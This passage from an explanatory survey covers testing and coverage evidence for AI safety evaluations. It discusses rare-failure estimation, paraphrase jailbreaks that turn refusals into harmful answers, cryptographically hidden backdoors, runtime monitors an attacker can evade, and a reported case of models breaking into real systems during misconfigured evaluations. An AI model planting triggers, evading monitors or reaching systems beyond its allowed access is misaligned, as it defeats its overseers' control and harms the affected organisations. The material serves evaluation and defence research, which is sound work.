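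Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned 0, while recombining activations tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In the five-neuron network, a tenth of inputs are above 0.9, a tenth of those are above 0.99, a tenth of those are above 0.999, and 99% of those fail. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.099% again, and a tester can estimate each one from a modest sample.

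Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations rather than text. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations but more scattered, and the better method depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates. Since almost no vector in activation space corresponds to a prompt, both methods could assign a positive probability to an output that no text produces.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a similar series of steps with actual prompts. They generate strings of tokens from random vectors and look for increasingly long or repetitive answers. The method needs only the model's replies, and it produced estimates for ten open-weight and two commercial models with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the source of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way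 to compare models under fixed conditions, not as measures of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Repeated sampling and forecasts

When a system samples its tokens, the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one later. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully under greedy decoding. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

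Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with fewer samples by steering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then using importance sampling to correct for the change. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording had large effects. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but one of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. A safe result for one wording therefore doesn't extend to similar wordings the way a Lipschitz bound extends to nearby inputs.

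A tester can also prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. If a harmful answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.001, so the probability of harm is at least 0.001. Further searching can only raise this bound.

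Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a small test set. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They estimated each test query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, using a scale on which a straight line means that −ln p changes by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

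Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, so the forecast for the worst query's p is e⁻², or 14%, in 10,000 queries and e⁻¹, or 37%, in 100,000.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some very large misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical model had an average error of a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

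Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, and there the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. All the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

### Attackers and planted triggers

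The tester's bound of 0.3% is correct for random inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs. Someone who knows the fault in the five-neuron network can enter 1 every time and cause a failure every time. Good–Turing estimates have the same weakness. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits them to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer.

Repetition also helps attackers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. That chance grows more slowly if some requests never work. If half the requests have no chance and the other half have a 2% chance per attempt, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts produce at least one success for only 43% of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation between requests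 with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities.

Testing is weakest against a fault that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues show how a dishonest developer can add a secret trigger to any model with a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme lets the holder of a secret key produce signatures that others can check but not forge. In outline, the altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the developer wants.

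The trigger is reachable, because the developer can produce an input that activates it at will. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding such an input. Even if the trigger were a single secret 256-bit string, 10³⁰ random guesses would have only about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of hitting it. Coverage guidance and solvers offer no general way around this, because a method that efficiently found valid signatures without the key would break the signature scheme.

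Goldwasser and her colleagues show that, for some training methods, the trigger can stay hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and don't apply to every planted trigger. Some triggers are much simpler, such as a white square in the corner of an image. Developers may not always need to find a trigger to defend against it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them.

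Wu and Hilton give a related example in which it is easy to estimate an output's probability but infeasible to find an input that produces it. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of the probability of a chosen code, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This estimate depends on knowing what the model computes, which a dishonest developer would hide.

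### Monitoring for unfamiliar activations

Developers can also prepare for untested activations by watching for them in use. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, propose a monitor that works as follows:

1. After training, the developers run the training data through the network again and store the on/off patterns it produces.
2. In use, the monitor compares the pattern for each new input with the stored ones by counting the neurons whose states differ.
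3. If no stored pattern is close enough, the monitor warns that the training data does not support the network's decision.

Suppose the training inputs for the five-neuron network ran from 0 to 0.8, and the monitor checks the first layer. No stored pattern has h3 on. If the monitor requires an exact match, it warns about every input above 0.999, including all the faulty ones. If it allows one neuron to differ, it never warns. Even the exact-match monitor would give no warning if the training data included one input above 0.999, because the pattern with h3 on would then be stored.

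*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes another kind of monitor that warns about the same events that neuron boundary coverage counts as targets. In the example, it would flag every input above 0.8. This would catch all the failures, but only about 0.5% of the warnings would be for actual failures.

Cheng and colleagues report that, with a suitable threshold, their monitors flagged a significant portion of misclassified test inputs with few false alarms. Choosing which neurons to monitor is still difficult. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, notes that the methods generally don't specify which layer to watch or how to treat familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. One method it describes monitors only the neurons whose values before the activation function were always above 0, or always below 0, for a given class,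 and warns when too many of them deviate.

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can look for inputs that cause a failure without producing an unfamiliar pattern. With other users, a warning can give developers a new input to label and add to the test suite. But the warning comes when the system is already in use, so it prevents harm only if the system has a safe response, such as slowing the car or handing the decision to a person.

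## How coverage serves as evidence in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation has to support a claim about a system in a particular use, such as "this chatbot will not encourage self-harm". Suppose a team lists 40 hazardous situations, tests the system in 36 of them and sees no failures. Coverage is 90%, but the system could still be unsafe if the list left out a hazard, if any of the four untested situations can occur, or if the tested inputs don't resemble those that users will supply.

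The strength of this evidence also depends on the test oracle. If the system failed three of the tests and the oracle misses half of all failures, the team has a one in eight chance of seeing a perfect result.

Anyone checking a safety argument needs the list of hazards, a record of which ones the team tested and how it judged the outputs, and an account of what is still undecided. Teams sometimes leave a hazard off the list because they believe it cannot happen, but that claim of unreachability needs its own evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had assumed that the models could not reach real systems, but the configuration allowed it.

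### Known and unknown scenarios in transport

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still fail to see a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
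|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Low sun dazzles the camera | The side of a polished tanker looks like open road, and nobody has thought of this |
| Not hazardous | A dry, empty motorway | A new kind of road sign that the system happens to handle well |

Engineers deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the system may operate, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards by driving long distances, randomizing simulations and studying incidents, and add each scenario they discover to the known ones.

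The targets of a coverage criterion are all known scenarios. Projection coverage, for example, combines weather, road types and other conditions that somebody has already named. Unknown scenarios aren't on the list of targets, so they don't count as untested, and a team could cover every target without knowing how many hazards it has missed. Random test drives give some information about these missed hazards, because a run without failures puts an upper bound on how often they are likely to occur in similar driving.

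In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". This evidence covers how the developer controlled the selection and labelling of data, and whether the data is representative. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants where the boundaries of the domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggests asking how the test evidence connects to the safety assessment and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

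Under EASA's guidance, developers also define an operational domain for the machine-learning component itself and use it to decide what data to collect. If the domain of a runway-detection camera includes wet runways at dusk but the test set contains no such images, developers can see the gap before they run any tests.

These requirements are not yet final rules. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August, adding advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA published its first formal rule proposal in November 2025 but had not yet responded to public comments on it in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

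The corresponding industry standard is also unfinished, so aircraft developers don't yet have a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, which is writing the standard under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, now due on 31 December, with supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

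### Neuron criteria on jailbreak prompts

The operational domain of a general-purpose chatbot is much harder to write down, since users can type anything. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Evaluators usually test for jailbreaks with fixed collections of harmful prompts and want to know whether a collection is varied enough.

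A tester can apply the neuron criteria directly by running the prompts through the model and recording which neurons they activate. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only five of these criteria can be adapted to large language models: neuron coverage, top-k neuron coverage, a count of distinct top-k patterns, a TensorFuzz measure that divides activation values into buckets, and NLC. K-multisection and boundary coverage are impractical because the tester would first have to run the whole training set through the model to find each neuron's activation range.

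Wei and colleagues tried all five criteria on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They started with a suite of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of over 400 prompts in 44 categories, then added other prompts. Neuron coverage was about 99% before they added anything. The number of distinct top-k patterns rose by 22% when they added successful jailbreak prompts, but by 41% when they added harmless everyday instructions. A tester who chose prompts to raise this count would therefore add everyday instructions rather than jailbreaks, even when trying to improve a jailbreak suite.

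The neuron criteria are working as designed here. Harmless instructions produce different activations, and any difference raises the coverage scores, whether or not it relates to safety.

### How RACC works

RACC stands for "representation-aware coverage criteria". Wei and colleagues try to ignore most of what goes on in the model and count only activity related to harmful requests:

1. The tester chooses a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested.
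2. The tool runs these prompts through the model and records the hidden state, a long list of activations, at a middle layer.
3. It subtracts the average hidden state and applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the prompts differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. It keeps the first 64 directions and treats each as a safety concept.
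4. For each test prompt, it measures how far the hidden state lies along each direction.
5. It calculates six coverage scores from these measurements. It repeats the procedure for four layers and averages the results.

The measurement in the fourth step is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average over the calibration set and v_j is direction j. Three of the scores treat the concepts one at a time, and the other three treat them in combination:

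| Score | Targets | A test hits the target if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | 64 directions | Its measurement on the direction is above 5 |
| Top-k feature | 64 directions | The direction is one of its two strongest |
| Feature intensity | 10 ranges for each direction | Its measurement falls in the range |
| Semantic cluster | 32 groups of similar calibration prompts | The group is the nearest one |
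| Pairwise concept | 2,016 pairs of directions | Both measurements are above 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary | The same 32 groups | The group is the nearest, but its centre is more than 8 away |

Suppose there are three directions, and two test prompts have measurements of (6, 1, 3) and (2, 7, 3) along them. The first prompt exceeds 5 on direction 1 and the second exceeds 5 on direction 2, so safety feature coverage is two of three, or 67%. With the lower threshold of 2.5, the first prompt covers the pair (1, 3) and the second covers (2, 3), so pairwise coverage is also 67%. A rewording of the first prompt might have measurements of (5.8, 1.2, 2.9), which would not raise either score.

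Wei and colleagues tested RACC on SORRY-Bench and on ORBench-Toxic, a collection of thousands of harmful prompts in ten categories. The table shows the average change in the six RACC scores and in the five neuron criteria after they added each kind of prompt:

| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
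| Rewordings of requests already in the suite | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC responds little to the harmless instructions, and less to rewordings than to new requests. When calibrated on only 10 prompts, it could not distinguish successful jailbreaks from rewordings, but using 20 prompts restored most of the pattern.

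The same preference makes RACC useful for cleaning up a large pool of prompts. Wei and colleagues built pools in which half the prompts were harmless or repetitive, then selected batches by how much each raised coverage. Halfway through the SORRY-Bench batches, 70% of the prompts selected using RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria, which is worse than choosing at random. In another pool, where 70% of the attacks had failed, selection using RACC had found about 110 successful attacks by the halfway point, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria.

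### Does RACC measure more than resemblance to known attacks?

RACC's targets come from its calibration set, so a suite might score well just by resembling that set. Wei and colleagues tested this by calibrating RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories and comparing suites of 100 prompts, each drawn from two categories. Compared with suites whose categories were both in the calibration set, suites with only one in the set scored 10% lower on average, and suites with neither scored 25% lower.

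The RACC paper presents this result as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on rather than detecting jailbreaks in general. That seems right, but it is also a serious limitation for a safety evaluation. A test suite that explores a kind of harm missing from the calibration set scores lower than one that repeats familiar kinds, even though the first may be the one that finds an unknown hazard.

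RACC measures more than how similar individual prompts are to the calibration set, because rewordings add little to the score. More varied suites also score higher. Among suites of 100 prompts, those with five categories of harm scored 21% higher than those with two, and those with all ten scored 52% higher. But the usual calibration set samples every category in the collection, so a suite with more categories also matches more of that set. RACC therefore seems to measure how widely a suite spreads over the kinds of attack the tester already knew about.

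The directions RACC uses may not represent safety. Every calibration prompt is harmful, so subtracting the average removes much of what harmful prompts have in common. The remaining directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, which could include topic, wording or length. One hundred prompts can differ along at most 99 directions, and RACC keeps 64 of them. When Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts that scored highest on five of the leading directions, most shared a recognisable topic, such as home-made weapons or self-harm. This suggests the directions represent topics more than degrees of danger.

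A harmless question on a sensitive topic can therefore score well. In one case study, the prompt that covered the most pairs of concepts was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 directions at once, which covers 276 of the 2,016 pairs. A chatbot should answer this question. The harmless instructions in the main experiment were easier to exclude because they came from a general collection and were mostly about other topics.

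RACC also responds to successful jailbreaks less consistently than the averages suggest. In separate runs on Vicuna with different settings, jailbreaks raised the three single-concept scores more than ordinary harmful requests did in only one of 24 comparisons, although Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks consistently raised them more. Kim and colleagues' objection to judging a criterion by the failures a test suite exposes also applies here.

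Coverage scores can't be compared between models. With the same thresholds, the starting suite from SORRY-Bench covered 45% of concept pairs in Vicuna, 48% in Llama 2 and 100% in Qwen 2.5. Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets its thresholds from the calibration data, but they tested it on Vicuna.

The experiments compare RACC only with neuron criteria, which are weak baselines. Counting prompt categories, or measuring how much the prompts differ in meaning, might work just as well and wouldn't require access to the model's hidden states. The models tested all had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so how RACC behaves on the largest models is also unknown. For now, RACC is best used to remove repetitive and irrelevant prompts from a test suite, but it can't show that the suite includes every kind of attack that matters.

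### Using a developer's own claims as targets

Targets can also come from a developer's *system card*, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and test results, and often includes statements about how the model behaves. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats these statements as a specification and examines which of them a safety benchmark tests. The paper applies its method, LEST, to the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three domains: self-harm and mental health, violence and other harmful content, and bias.

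1. A program found the relevant sections and extracted 178 candidate statements.
2. Three researchers decided by majority vote which statements were claims about the model. This left 56.
3. They decided which claims a prompt could help to confirm or contradict. There were 29.
4. They matched these claims with prompts from SORRY-Bench. A shared topic was not enough, because the answer to the prompt had to be evidence about that particular claim. Only 17 claims had a matching prompt.
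5. They identified the claims for which refusal was the right test oracle, meaning that a harmful answer would contradict the claim. There were 11, of which nine had a matching prompt.
6. A program rewrote the benchmark prompts, ran them on both models and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but answered the rewritten version.
7. The researchers checked these cases by hand and traced the genuine ones back to the claims.

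Of the 27 claims that prompts could not test, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't reproduce. Another six concerned one component in isolation, such as a filter, and no prompt could objectively settle the last three. A developer might have good evidence for any of these claims, but someone who can only talk to the model can't check it.

The fifth step matters because the same answer can contradict one claim and support another. One system card states that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". A harmful answer is consistent with that statement, so a tester would be wrong to treat every harmful answer as a violation of it.

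### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Moshood and colleagues used 97 prompts from 15 of SORRY-Bench's categories. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of them in their original wording, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Testing only that wording would have given refusal rates above 95% for both models.

The program then altered the prompts in seven ways. It could replace words with near-synonyms, add or delete an adjective or adverb, switch between first and third person, paraphrase the whole request, or substitute one identity group for another. It could also apply several changes in succession. After versions that were ungrammatical, too far from the original or too close to it were removed, 1,836 rewritten prompts remained.

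Three automated classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority decided. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt and apparently complied with the rewritten one. The researchers then checked whether the rewritten request was still harmful:

| Judgement on the rewritten request | Cases |
|---|---|
| Still harmful | 88 |
| No longer harmful in the same way | 159 |
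| Unclear | 47 |
| Researchers could not agree | 18 |

For the 135 cases judged harmful or unclear, the researchers also checked whether the model had done what the request asked. It had in 19 cases and had not in 94, and the other 22 were unclear or disputed. All 19 involved rewritten requests that the researchers had judged still harmful. These genuine failures made up 6.1% of the cases the classifiers had flagged.

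The rewriting program worked better than it appears from these figures. In a sample of 150 rewritten prompts, 89% kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the prompts whose answers were flagged. The second figure is lower because a model is much more likely to answer a request that has become harmless. Suppose 107 of 1,000 rewritten prompts have become harmless and the model answers all of them, but it complies with only 1% of the other 893. The classifiers would then flag about 116 answers, of which nine, or 8%, would be genuine failures. As genuine failures become rarer, answers to harmless prompts make up a larger share of those flagged.

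EASA's paper states that an AI tool used in aviation may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output in safety-related work without such checks. By the same principle, an evaluator who published the 312 failures would have relied on three unqualified classifiers.

The researchers checked only the flagged responses, so they would have missed any harmful answer that the classifiers labelled as a refusal. They also didn't count the seven original prompts that the models appeared to answer, because LEST tests for a change from refusal to compliance. The true number of failures could therefore be higher than 19.

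### "Not covered" and "no counterexample observed"

The 56 claims ended up in five groups:

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Prompts cannot test the claim | 27 |
| Prompts could test it, but no prompt in the benchmark set did | 12 |
| A prompt exercised it, but refusal was the wrong oracle | 8 |
| Tested, no counterexample observed | 3 |
| Tested, counterexample found | 6 |

LEST reached a result on only nine of the 56 claims, and human-checked failures contradicted six of those nine.

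Moshood and colleagues report a claim as *not covered* if the benchmark contains no prompt that exercises it. They report *no counterexample observed* if such prompts exist but none of their rewritten versions produced a confirmed failure. Two of the 11 claims about refusals were not covered, and three had no observed counterexample. A report that listed only violations would make all five look equally good, although nobody had tested two of them.

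Neither label means that a violation is unreachable, and the surjectivity results for transformers give no reason to expect that. The rewritten prompts also aren't a random sample of what users type, so the usual upper bound on the failure rate doesn't apply.

Five of the six contradictions come from two answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had only one confirmed failure in the self-harm domain, but that answer contradicted four claims because a prompt can be matched with several. One answer about bias contradicted a fifth claim. The sixth claim was about GPT-5.5, which had seven confirmed failures involving violence and other harmful content.

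The other ten confirmed failures contradicted no claim. Six were harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 to requests about violence and similar content, but the prompts didn't match either of the two claims under test. Four were biased answers from GPT-5.5. Moshood and colleagues had found 25 claims for that model, all about violence and other harmful content and none about bias. Coverage of claims therefore gives developers an incentive to promise less, because testers then have fewer claims to contradict.

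Some of the matches between prompts and claims are also disputable. The claim about bias came from a passage on Claude's results on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, and ends with the statement that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". A rewritten prompt led the model to list slurs against Asian Americans, which it presented as potentially useful for education or content moderation, and it did so again in all four repeat runs. Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample because the end of the claim is worded generally. Someone could reasonably reply that the claim covers only results on BBQ.

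The researchers' own agreement reflects this difficulty. They measured it with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. If they agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 60%, κ is 0.5. The annotators reached a κ of 0.91 when deciding what counts as a claim, but only 0.46 when deciding whether refusal was the right oracle and 0.56 when checking the apparent failures. The step from a harmful answer to a broken claim is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

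The study used one benchmark, three domains and two models, and the models ran without the system prompt a finished product would normally add. The program that selected sections missed five of the 15 relevant ones, though none of the five contained a testable claim about refusals. A different benchmark might test some of the 12 claims this one missed. The method of recording the gaps is probably the most useful result, because other evaluators can apply it to their own tests.

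### Why a list of behaviours has no natural total

A list of behaviours has no fixed size, unlike the set of branches in a program. Suppose a suite covers 40 of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, or 91%. Splitting one of the four missing categories into ten narrower ones would lengthen the list to 53 and lower coverage to 75%, even though neither the suite nor the model had changed.

Claims in a document are also hard to count. Moshood and colleagues cite a study by Khuu and colleagues that found 74 claims in the system card for GPT-5 and traced them to 22 implicit requirements. An evaluator could use either number as the denominator when calculating coverage. Counting claims gives more weight to subjects on which the developer wrote many sentences, and the number of requirements depends on how the analyst groups the claims.

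The number of different tests depends on how much prompts must differ to count as separate tests. LEST kept a rewritten prompt only if enough of its words differed from the original and from the other versions it had kept. The researchers chose a setting between the loosest they tried, which kept 11,081 prompts, and the strictest, which kept 205.

Evaluators can make a coverage percentage meaningful by deciding in advance which items to count and publishing the list. Cheng and colleagues do this for driving conditions, and aviation teams do it when they trace tests to requirements. Even then, the percentage applies only to that list. It doesn't measure how much of a language model's possible behavior has been tested, because nobody knows how many hazards are missing from the list or how finely to divide them.

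### What evaluators report instead

Evaluators of language models mostly report failure or refusal rates on named sets of prompts. The denominator is the number of prompts they ran, which anyone can check. The rate applies only to those prompts and the judge that labelled the answers, so evaluators need to state both with the rate.

The choice of unit still makes a large difference. The same 19 confirmed failures in the LEST experiment can produce three very different figures:

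| Unit | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts run on a model that had refused the original | 19 of 3,417 | 0.6% |
| Original prompts, counted separately for each model, with at least one failing rewrite | 11 of 167 | 6.6% |
| Tested claims about refusals | 6 of 9 | 67% |

The first rate comes closest to measuring how often a slightly altered request succeeds. The second comes closest to measuring how many requests have at least one slightly altered version that succeeds, and the third to measuring how many of the developers' tested statements have a known exception. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model might care most about the second rate, because a determined user can keep rewording a request until one version works.

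Some researchers, including Angell and colleagues and Jones and colleagues, also report how a risk grows with repeated sampling or with the size of a deployment. These figures are more informative than a single pass or fail, but they depend on the requests and the judge in the same way.

A claim-by-claim record shows which claims a benchmark tested, which a refusal rate can't show. A rate above 95% on SORRY-Bench would look the same whether the benchmark tested all 29 testable claims or only 17. With the record, a reader can see which 12 were missed and ask the developer for tests of those.
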